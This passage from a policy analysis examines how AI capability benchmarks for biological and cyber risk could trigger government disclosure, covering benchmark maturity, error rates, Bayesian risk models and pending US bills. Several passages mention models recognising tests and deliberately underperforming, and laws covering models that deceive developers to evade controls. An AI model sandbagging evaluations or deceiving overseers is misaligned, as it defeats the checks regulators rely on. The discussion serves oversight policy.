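Many of these placements depend on the result. For instance, the Forum would normally publish the name of a tested model, but not if the report would direct attackers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. It would let evaluators share the weakness more widely once the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

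The Forum also reports an argument for publishing more details when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details are less likely to help anyone cause harm. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the harmful information private. The public would still learn that the model had crossed the threshold, so this industry proposal is more open than the executive order, which does not require anyone to announce that a model is covered.

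If an agency that adopted this rule published full results for every model below the threshold and a single line for every model above it, the short report would signal danger. That is acceptable if officials intend to announce the result anyway. If they want to keep it confidential for a few weeks while a developer adds safeguards, they should delay every report by the same amount.

The tiers do not resolve a disagreement among experts about how much to publish on elicitation. Many wanted full publication, but the Forum put the details in the middle tier. It suggested that the public could still learn general facts, such as the number of hours testers spent. Those facts would at least help readers judge whether a low score was the result of careless testing.

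### Who could build a classified biological benchmark

The Energy Department's national laboratories are best placed to start. They and the NNSA already know how to test a commercial model in a secure environment and turn the findings into something a company can use. Los Alamos has also run a pilot uplift trial in biology. But the NNSA specialises in nuclear weapons, so different people would need to write the questions for a biological benchmark.

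The NSA also has secure computers and cleared staff, so it could host a biological test or contribute intelligence to one. But virology is far from its usual field, so the agency would be a poor choice to write the test alone.

CAISI knows AI evaluation better than either, and developers already work with it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Congress gives it only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's because it counts a temporary loan that brought CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

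Ten million dollars would easily pay for a question set like the Virology Capabilities Test. But if CAISSI also ran two trials a year, as METR suggests, and each cost as much as the 2025 laboratory trial, they would take up 38% of its regular budget, before any spending on testing models for hacking. Secure facilities would add to the cost. Transformer reported that one bill before Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, while a draft that had not yet been introduced would authorise $100 million.

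Leadership may be a bigger obstacle than money. The White House removed one director of the centre in April after four days, his successor resigned within months, and in November the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and funding, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

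Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and his office refused to release the framework. If a biological benchmark were run under this arrangement, the same small group would influence both the tests and what the public hears about them.

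Dividing the work would be safer. The national laboratories could write and hold the dangerous tasks, using intelligence from the NSA, while CAISI wrote the public method, dealt with developers and published the results that were safe to release. Biologists outside government with security clearances could check the answer key. Much of the benchmark could remain private without being classified, which would let more outside biologists take part.

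Even a well-run CAISSI might have little effect on what happens after a test. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's intervention took the model offline in June, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

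## How reliable a benchmark must be before it triggers disclosure

Officials have little reason to act on a test whose error rate is unknown. A test can flag a harmless model, which burdens the developer and takes up evaluators' time, or it can miss a dangerous one. How many errors an agency can tolerate depends on what it does about flagged models.

### Criteria for a mature benchmark

A rule that applies only once a benchmark is "mature" needs criteria for maturity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes three from earlier work on risk modelling: the best models must not have saturated the benchmark, other groups must have confirmed its results, and it must bear directly on the risk. A benchmark could meet all three and still take too long to run, or fail to detect a model that underperforms on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice and the reporting standard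 from McCaslin and colleagues suggest further checks.

| Criterion | What an agency would check |
|---|---|
| Path from score to harm | A written account says which obstacle to an attack the test measures, and which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Human baseline | Enough qualified people have taken the test under conditions comparable to the model's |
| Room above the best models | The best current model scores well below the maximum |
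| Repeatable results | Repeated runs and rewordings give similar scores, graders agree, and a second group can reproduce the result |
| Strong elicitation | Testers used a version without refusals, suitable tools and a stated computing budget |
| Resistance to leaked answers | Models do about as well on new questions as on old ones |
| Resistance to test recognition and deliberate underperformance | Models do about as well when the task looks like ordinary work, and testers have searched for hidden ability |
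| Run time | Testing and interpretation both fit within the access window |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no biological test that was unsaturated, validated by the field and broad enough to cover a whole attack. The Virology Capabilities Test met the first two conditions but covered only part of an attack. Anthropic's uplift trials came closest to covering a whole attack, but outsiders could not repeat them.

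For hacking, the paper's preferred test was The Last Ones, the British government's simulated attack on a company network. In July 2026 the test met the paper's conditions fairly well, although no other group had reproduced the results. By December the newest OpenAI models were solving a much harder simulated network in every completed run, so The Last Ones was probably too easy to show differences between them. Any finding that a benchmark is mature should therefore have an expiry date.

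The path from score to harm is the hardest criterion to meet. For each type of attack, the paper estimates the expected harm in a year as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. A cyber range gives some evidence about P, and surveys of crime victims help to estimate the total harm from cybercrime. The authors filled in the rest with their own assumptions. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

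That estimate assumes defenders gain nothing from AI. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from simple, high-volume crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The paper sensibly avoids basing its threshold on such uncertain figures, but readers can see which assumptions matter. For biology, the paper gives no values for N or h because there have been too few attacks to estimate them.

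Its proposed cyber threshold is simpler. A model crosses the threshold when its success rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, given a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger disclosure. But it specifies the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%, so one lucky run would still be enough. An agency could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten attempts, since two give a lower end of 2.5% and three give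 6.7%.

Anthropic's uplift trials show why confidence intervals matter in biology too. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written protocols by 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. It later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that these figures came from small samples and had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later dip might both be noise. If disclosure had depended on reaching 2, Opus 4.5 would have fallen short by 0.03, a difference the trials were probably too small to measure.

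Grading adds more uncertainty when answers are open-ended. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of tests for AI agents, argues that a benchmark result without evidence of how well its graders agree is incomplete, like a medical measurement from an unvalidated instrument. Several of the harder biology and chemistry tests use AI graders, so an agency should have specialists grade a sample of the same answers before relying on the scores.

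Recent system cards describe models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that this could have lowered some scores. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) says that methods for detecting deliberate underperformance are underdeveloped. No benchmark can yet fully rule out such underperformance. An agency should therefore give more weight to a high score than to a low one, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it, provided testers have ruled out leaked answers and shortcuts.

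Run time should include the time needed to understand the results, which McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report. Under the executive order, the 30-day access window applies to models the government has already designated, so the test that triggers designation should finish before the window opens. If the test took 18 of the 30 days, as SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra would have, officials would have only 12 days left to examine the model and decide what to do.

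### What it means when a test flags a model

A test that seems good can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and the agency can choose between two tests.

| | Weak test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models it catches | 90% | 95% |
| Share of harmless models it wrongly flags | 20% | 5% |
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
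| Harmless models flagged, out of 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 33% | 68% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The weak test classifies 81% of all models correctly, but two thirds of those it flags are harmless. This happens because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. If *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

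p = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the chance that a flagged model was dangerous would fall to 4% with the weak test and 16% with the better one. If 30% were dangerous, the chances would be 66% and 89%.

Nobody knows the true share, and the people best placed to estimate it each lack different expertise. Nguyen argues in his contribution to Ferren and Nguyen that AI companies tend to see existential risk everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which risks officials can act on. He says security officials also see risk everywhere but lack the technical knowledge to tell new threats from familiar ones.

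A second test can help a great deal when the first is inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that developers can use in sequence. Developers first compare a new model's scores with those of a model they already consider safe. If that comparison is inconclusive, they test the new model for particular skills whose absence experts think holds attackers back. If the model has those skills, they simulate a large part of an attack, for instance in an uplift trial with novices.

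Suppose the agency ran the weak test on every model and the better test only on the 270 models that the weak one flagged. The better test would flag about 86 of the 90 dangerous models and 9 of the 180 harmless ones, so a model flagged by both tests would have about a 90% chance of being dangerous.

That calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two sets of written biology questions could both flag a model that explains laboratory work well but cannot help a novice do it, so the second set would add little information. The second test should measure something different, such as what people achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.

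### When acting on a flag is worthwhile

Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a dangerous model. If a flagged model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting costs less when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose acting means only asking the developer for a confidential notice, and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as requesting a needless notice. Acting is then justified if more than 1/21, or about 5%, of flagged models are dangerous. The weak test easily meets this threshold because 33% of the models it flags are dangerous. If acting means blocking a release, and a mistaken block is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50%. Only the better test meets that threshold on its own, since 68% of the models it flags are dangerous.

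In this example, 10% of all models are dangerous, which is above the 5% bar, so an agency with no test should ask every developer for a notice. The weak test is useful mainly for identifying models that do not need a notice. A model it does not flag has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, well below the bar.

Deliberate underperformance could make that reassurance unsafe. If some dangerous models hid their abilities, so that the weak test caught only half of the dangerous ones, it would miss 50, and an unflagged model would have a 6.5% chance of being dangerous. That is above the bar, so the agency would again need a notice for every model. Good elicitation and resistance to underperformance therefore matter most for a notice rule. For a rule that blocks releases, the bigger concern is that a harmless model will score high, so how well scores predict harm matters most.

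The harm attributed to a missed notice should include only what acting on the notice could have prevented. A disaster might cost trillions of dollars, but if officials would have done nothing with an early notice, missing it did little harm. This is a serious problem in biology, where defenders have no quick patch to apply. A notice would be more useful if officials had a plan for acting on it, such as checking a developer's safeguards before release. A needless notice also does harm beyond the paperwork if it takes a scarce biologist away from a more worrying model.

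Unlike the test in the example, real tests have unknown error rates. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, researchers need models already known to be dangerous. Even if they had ten and the test caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. In biology, they have no model that a published laboratory trial has shown to give novices a large advantage. An agency could still use the formula to identify what people disagree about, because a critic who thinks a notice rule is premature would have to say whether the test is too poor, the danger too rare or the notice too burdensome.

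### The proposal to use Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the probabilities that such a rule would need. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in January, before the executive order. They criticise developers' cyber thresholds for their vague wording and for treating a model as risky above a fixed line and safe below it.

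Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows that show which variables influence which others. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the rest.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. Their variables include how well a model writes, how well email filters work and whether an employee opens a malicious message. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that filters let through 20% of clumsy messages and 40% of convincing ones, and that employees open 10% of the clumsy messages they receive and 50% of the convincing ones. Attackers would then succeed with 2% of their clumsy messages and 20% of their convincing ones. If 10% of their messages were convincing, their overall success rate would be 3.8%. If a model raised that share to 80%, the rate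 would rise to 16.4%.

A test of the model's writing would help estimate the 80%, and a study of email filters might change the 40%. Analysts could then vary each number to see which one affects the result most. This is an advantage over a single benchmark score, which would not fall if companies improved their filters.

The proposal does not set a threshold. A network can estimate the probability of an outcome labelled "intolerable", but people have to decide which outcomes deserve that label, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a societal rather than a statistical question. Officials would also have to decide how high the probability must be before they act, and the cost formula could help them do so.

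The paper also acknowledges that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. In the phishing example, nobody knows what score on a writing test would correspond to 80% of messages being convincing. Without such a method, a network could give a precise-looking answer based largely on guesses.

Even in hacking, a more developed model still needs much work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores as inputs to Bayesian networks for nine attack scenarios. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. By July 2026, AI models had also reached about 93% on Cybench, one of the benchmarks, so that input was already saturated.

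### Whether biology has the data for it

Cyber analysts can correct some of their guesses using incident reports, databases of software flaws and repeated attacks on simulated networks. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues consider cyber particularly suitable for Bayesian networks. But they also cite successful uses in fields with little data, such as ecology and shipping accidents, where analysts rely more on expert judgement. A shortage of past attacks therefore does not by itself rule out Bayesian networks for biology.

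When data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as though it came from a small number of observations, and then add real observations as they arrive. The laboratory trial from 2025 provides enough data to try this for one variable. Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks. Suppose analysts gave that forecast the weight of ten participants, an arbitrary choice. In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the updated estimate would be

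(2.7 + 4) / (10 + 77) = 7.7%

A single trial would therefore correct most of the forecasters' error. But it would improve only the estimate of laboratory skill, and only for people using mid-2025 models. Researchers have no comparable data on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they would succeed at the stages outside the laboratory, or how much harm they would do. For those estimates, the network would still rely on the experts' original guesses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly concludes that better surveys can sharpen these guesses, but that nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened.

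*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) instead proposes a simulation-based score for the biological threat from novices who use AI. It divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values to show how uncertainty at each stage affects the total. It cannot show whether the experts chose the wrong range of values.

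*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sketches a biological threshold based on this kind of simulation. Roughly, a model would cross it if at least a tenth of the simulations showed it more than doubling the chance of a successful attack. The improvement would also have to come mainly from the stages that currently hold attackers back, because models already do well at planning. If "dangerous" means more than doubling the chance of success, this rule amounts to acting when there is a 10% probability that the model is dangerous. The formula for weighing misses against false alarms would justify acting at 10% if a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

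The paper presents this only as a target because the necessary expert estimates do not exist yet. An agency could build a biological network now to see which missing number matters most, and pay for research on that number. The agency should not use the network's output to decide which models to designate, because a few experts' guesses about attack rates could easily determine that output.

### Waiting for better tests or acting now

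One argument for waiting is that a bad test could be worse than none. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that rules built on saturated or leaked benchmarks rest on "an unreliable foundation". A model could satisfy a regulator even if its abilities and risks differed greatly from what its score suggested. *Measurement Without Validity* accepts that current tests of AI agents give some indication of what models can do, but calls the tests' weaknesses "a governance failure" when people use the results for safety certification or regulatory claims.

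Premature thresholds could also make later, better tests less useful. With the weak test in the example, an agency would flag two harmless models for every dangerous one. If each flag led to a 30-day review, developers would soon have good reason to stop volunteering their models. Officials who had seen many false alarms might stop reading the reports closely. The simple formula leaves out these effects on later tests because it treats each model separately.

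The main argument for acting now is that a mature test may arrive too late. Nguyen warns that institutions which cannot keep pace with AI will "assess yesterday's models against yesterday's threats". If an agency waited for a biological benchmark to meet all eight criteria, models might outgrow the benchmark, as they outgrew The Last Ones, before officials approved it.

Open-weight models, which SecureBio estimates are about four months behind closed ones in biology, make it riskier to wait for a mature test. If the test arrived a year after the first dangerous closed model, people might have been downloading a comparable open model for eight months, and no disclosure rule could get those copies back.

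Even if officials wait, weak tests will still influence important decisions, and developers will keep interpreting the scores on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments already rely partly on benchmarks and other evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, even though the tests vary in quality.

The case for waiting for a more reliable benchmark is strong for rules that block or delay a release, because no biological benchmark has an established link to real harm. It is much weaker for a confidential notice, as long as officials can use the notice and missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends supplementing capability thresholds with other evidence and pairing fixed benchmarks with updated ones. An agency could follow this advice by treating a high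 score as a reason to ask the developer for more information, without declaring the model dangerous.

Those who favour waiting could reasonably fear that a temporary rule would become permanent, or that officials would use a notice threshold to restrict releases. The agency could reduce these risks by setting a date for the threshold to lapse unless the benchmark has met more of the criteria. Before that date, it could run laboratory trials on some models the benchmark had flagged and some it had not. The results would give the first real estimates of the benchmark's error rates, which the agency could not get by waiting for others to produce a mature benchmark.

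## How a result would lead to disclosure

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. On 10 January, the company's biologists test a version that does not refuse requests, and it reaches the score at which the government wants to be told about a model's biological capability. Perhaps 20 people then know the result, all of them at the company. How useful the result is to anyone else depends on whom the company tells, what it gives them and how much those people can still change before 1 March.

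### From a test score to a release decision

Under the June order the company could keep the result to itself, because the order covers only hacking and developers take part by choice. Suppose the government has added biology to Section 3 without changing anything else, and the company takes part. It sends a confidential notice within a few days. Government testers repeat the benchmark, and on 30 January the NSA's director designates Heron a covered frontier model, which starts the 30-day access window.

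Besides the score, the testers need to know which version of Heron the company tested and with what tools, how close it came to any higher threshold, and who inside the company already uses it. They also need a copy without safeguards, to test what the model can do, and the copy intended for customers, to test how much of that the safeguards prevent.

Most other people need information about Heron rather than access to it:

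| Recipient | What they would receive | What they could do in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Both copies of the model and the full results | Confirm the score and look for ways round the safeguards |
| The official who designates models | The confirmed result and the company's release plan | Ask for changes before release |
| Health officials | A general account of which threats the model makes easier | Review stockpiles and start longer projects |
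| Companies that make DNA to order | Only the weakness in their own checks | Update their screening software |
| Other AI developers | A description of any weakness in the safeguards | Check their own models for it |
| The public | Nothing before release, then the finding and its limits | Judge the company's claims |

None of the three departments that run the Section 3 process is responsible for public health, so somebody would have to add health officials.

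SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days and produced preliminary findings after four. At the same pace, Heron's developer would hear about any serious problems on 3 February and receive the full report on 17 February. It would then have 12 days to repair the safeguards and let the testers try them again.

The company could then release Heron as planned, add refusals, limit the model's advanced biology capabilities to users whose identity has been checked, or postpone the launch. The order leaves that choice to the company. Officials can object, but Section 3 does not specify how much their objection counts. A biological version of the order should settle in advance who judges the safeguards and what happens on 1 March if the company and the officials still disagree.

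### What early notice achieves in hacking and in biology

When a model finds a software flaw, disclosure can give the software's maker much of what they need to fix it, because the finding shows them where to look. A biological result more often shows that a model has a skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, and defenders can't remove that skill by repairing a flaw.

Fixing DNA screening is the closest biological equivalent to patching software. Companies that synthesize DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and several models have scored far above human experts on the ABC-Bench task of getting past such checks. If Heron did the same, the testers could privately show the companies what their screening software had missed.

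The benefit of early notice would be less certain in biology than in software, because notice achieves little unless nearly every supplier acts on it. A hospital that repairs a software flaw is safer even if other hospitals don't repair it, but if nine DNA companies out of ten improve their screening, an attacker can still order from the tenth.

Strengthening safeguards is quicker because the developer controls them. When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing requests in its screening test, OpenAI supplied a corrected version within two weeks. This is the best public evidence that 30 days of notice can be useful in biology.

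A company can also limit user access quickly if it already has a way to check identities. But SecureBio describes the current rules as a patchwork in which some developers restrict whole categories of users and others release their models openly. A user turned away by one company can try another, so SecureBio wants a national standard. A strict standard would burden students and small laboratories with legitimate reasons to seek access, and officials should consider that burden.

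Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer. Suppose a new vaccine takes 12 months, and open-weight models catch up with Heron four months after its release, which is SecureBio's estimate of the usual gap. With 30 days' notice before release, vaccine work would start only five months before anyone could download a comparable model. To finish in time, the work would have to begin eight months before release, when Heron might still be in training. Health officials would therefore learn more from regular reports on how quickly scores are rising than from a single warning about one model.

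In biology, early notice would mostly prevent the harm that better safeguards and access limits can stop, at least during the first few months.

### Models used in-house and models anyone can download

The access window is counted back from a model's release, so a model used only inside the company never has one. Suppose Heron's developer cancelled the launch and gave the model to 500 of its own researchers. Misuse would be much less likely among them than among several million customers. But someone could still steal the weights, and a model can do damage from inside a company, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

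The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a rule can miss such a case. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order them to slow or shut down a system. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would apparently not have applied to the attack, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

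A biological threshold could avoid this gap by counting the deadline for notice from the test result. Heron's developer would then have to give notice soon after 10 January, whether or not it ever released the model. Another option is to require testing before employees start using a model. That rule would need to define "using" carefully, because employees have to run a model to test it. The duty might begin when they first use it for any other work.

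If the developer planned to publish Heron's weights, the decision on 1 March would be much harder to reverse, because the developer could not later add refusals or cut off a suspicious customer. Testers should therefore judge an open-weight model mainly by what it can do without safeguards. The developer's realistic choices are to publish the model, withhold it or train a version with less of the dangerous knowledge.

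Developers abroad have little reason to tell the U.S. government about a dangerous capability. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. The ban might protect federal computers, but it would not stop others from downloading a model and asking it about pathogens. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to report such a capability when the developer won't.

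### The coordinated disclosure proposal of 2024

Two years before the June order, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that gives outsiders that role. It adapts the practice of security researchers, who tell the people who can fix a software flaw before they tell the public. A dual-use capability is one that people could use for harm or for defence. Joe O'Brien later raised the problem of internal models in the IAPS commentary on the order.

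In their scheme, "finders", who can be developers or independent researchers, report dangerous capabilities to a single government coordinator. Some reports would be mandatory. The coordinator passes the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. Each group of defender agencies has a lead agency responsible for following up.

Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, whereas the coordinator in this scheme mainly has to get reports to the right experts. That suits biology better, since the coordinator wouldn't need to understand both viruses and hacking. In Heron's case, it could send the result to health officials and report the weakness in DNA screening to the companies concerned.

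O'Brien and colleagues covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that evade human control. They took this list from President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which already required some reports on capabilities. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They found that developers and others had reasons not to report, and that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as deception by models.

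Two examples, one from hacking and one from biology, show how a result would lead to disclosure. In the hacking example, a developer finds an offensive capability before release, and the government and AI companies use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the biological example, improvements to an openly available design tool meaningfully help with pathogen design, so governments follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually. The responses differ in pace because software can be patched faster than vaccines can be developed. The biological example also covers specialised tools, which a threshold based on chatbots' test scores would not cover.

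The proposal assumes that tests exist and will improve, so it does not help an agency choose the score that would trigger disclosure. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A developer afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that doubted its legal protection might report nothing. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a shared system for ranking reports by urgency, modelled on one that security specialists use for software flaws.

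Once a software maker has repaired a flaw, researchers can usually publish the details with much less risk. But biologists may have no equivalent repair, so the details of a biological threat could stay dangerous for years. A biological scheme would therefore need a separate rule for what the public eventually learns.

### The bills in Congress and California's law

Lawmakers have since produced several designs that would rely less on developers' goodwill, and Anthropic has drafted its own. The table compares them with California's existing law.

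| | Dangers covered | What leads to disclosure | Who receives it | When | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Planned release of a covered or substantially modified model | NSA | Before release, with a review of 30 days and possibly 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from advanced models in general | Planned release | Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Before release | Regulator can refuse approval |
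| SAFE AI Act | Dangers from advanced models, including loss of human oversight | Planned internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Before that use | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Catastrophic risks | Release, serious incidents and risks from internal use | The public and the Commerce Department | Public report by the time of release | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict development |
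| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, as grounds for blocking | New models, major incidents and imminent risks | The public and the Commerce Department | 72 hours for an evaluator who finds an imminent risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Release and serious incidents | The public and the state | Public report by release; usually 15 days for incidents | None |

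The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to the extension Bearman proposed. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. A substantially modified model would need a new review.

With the extension, a review could last 60 days. The sessions of the 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks, so repeating them would leave four days for preparation and analysis. Four new frontier models came out during those eight weeks, or about 26 a year. At that rate, the NSA would have about two reviews running at any time if each took 30 days, and about four if each took 60. Reviewing modified models would add to that number.

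If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which protects companies from an agency that never answers. The company could still tighten a closed model's safeguards afterwards. But if the NSA missed the deadline for an open-weight model because it had too few biologists, dangerous weights could end up online permanently. The bill would be safer with a different default for open-weight models.

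Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about nuclear weapons and classified hacking tests, but the argument is weaker for biology, where SecureBio has already built many of the tests.

MONITOR and SAFE AI would go further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime. Heron's developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it, and independent organisations would do the verification.

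Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would work inside the company and test Heron before its own staff deployed it, so officials might learn the result as early as the company did. The bill would also let CAISI, now CAISSI, limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI research. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

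Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, routine testing would start around July 2028.

FRONTIER relies more on public reporting. The July version would require developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or at release, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers could redact parts to protect public safety or national security, so the Heron result might reach the public on 1 March with its most important details missing. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

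Employees and members of the public could also send confidential incident reports to the government. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, notes that the bill did not protect whistleblowers. If Heron's developer kept quiet, one of its biologists could lose their job for reporting the company.

The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A capability test is poor evidence of imminence. It can suggest that Heron would help a novice, but not that any novice is planning an attack. A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" danger would be even weaker evidence. Imminence is a reasonable standard for an emergency shutdown, but a rule for early notice needs a much lower one.

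The same difficulty affects Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term, foreseeable danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts adds that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far caused no harm on that scale. The department could still use the power, since the test concerns future harm, but it would need more than a benchmark score to win.

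Below that level, the draft would require covered developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to block, but a court hearing would also give officials a reason to collect proper evidence before they acted.

California's SB 53 requires public disclosure but gives the state no power to stop a release. Under the law as enacted in 2025, large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk. Developers must also report on new frontier models by the time of release and generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as one in which companies disclose evidence and public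 bodies check their claims. It says the state still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

Heron's score would not count as an incident under SB 53. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that an incident under the state laws generally requires actual harm, although the laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. California would therefore probably learn of Heron's biological ability from the report at release, too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

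Similar laws have followed in New York and Illinois, and a federal law could replace some of them. FRONTIER's original version would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would instead let states keep more protective laws. SAFE AI and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Whether state laws stay in force matters most if a federal law takes 18 months to start working, because they would be the main binding rules in the meantime.

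Other proposals are less developed. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards covering chemical and biological threats, with independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

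### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

For now, the White House prefers to let companies check themselves. At the meeting on 3 December, the signatories of its September accord agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and CNA reports that they will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance by the same date.

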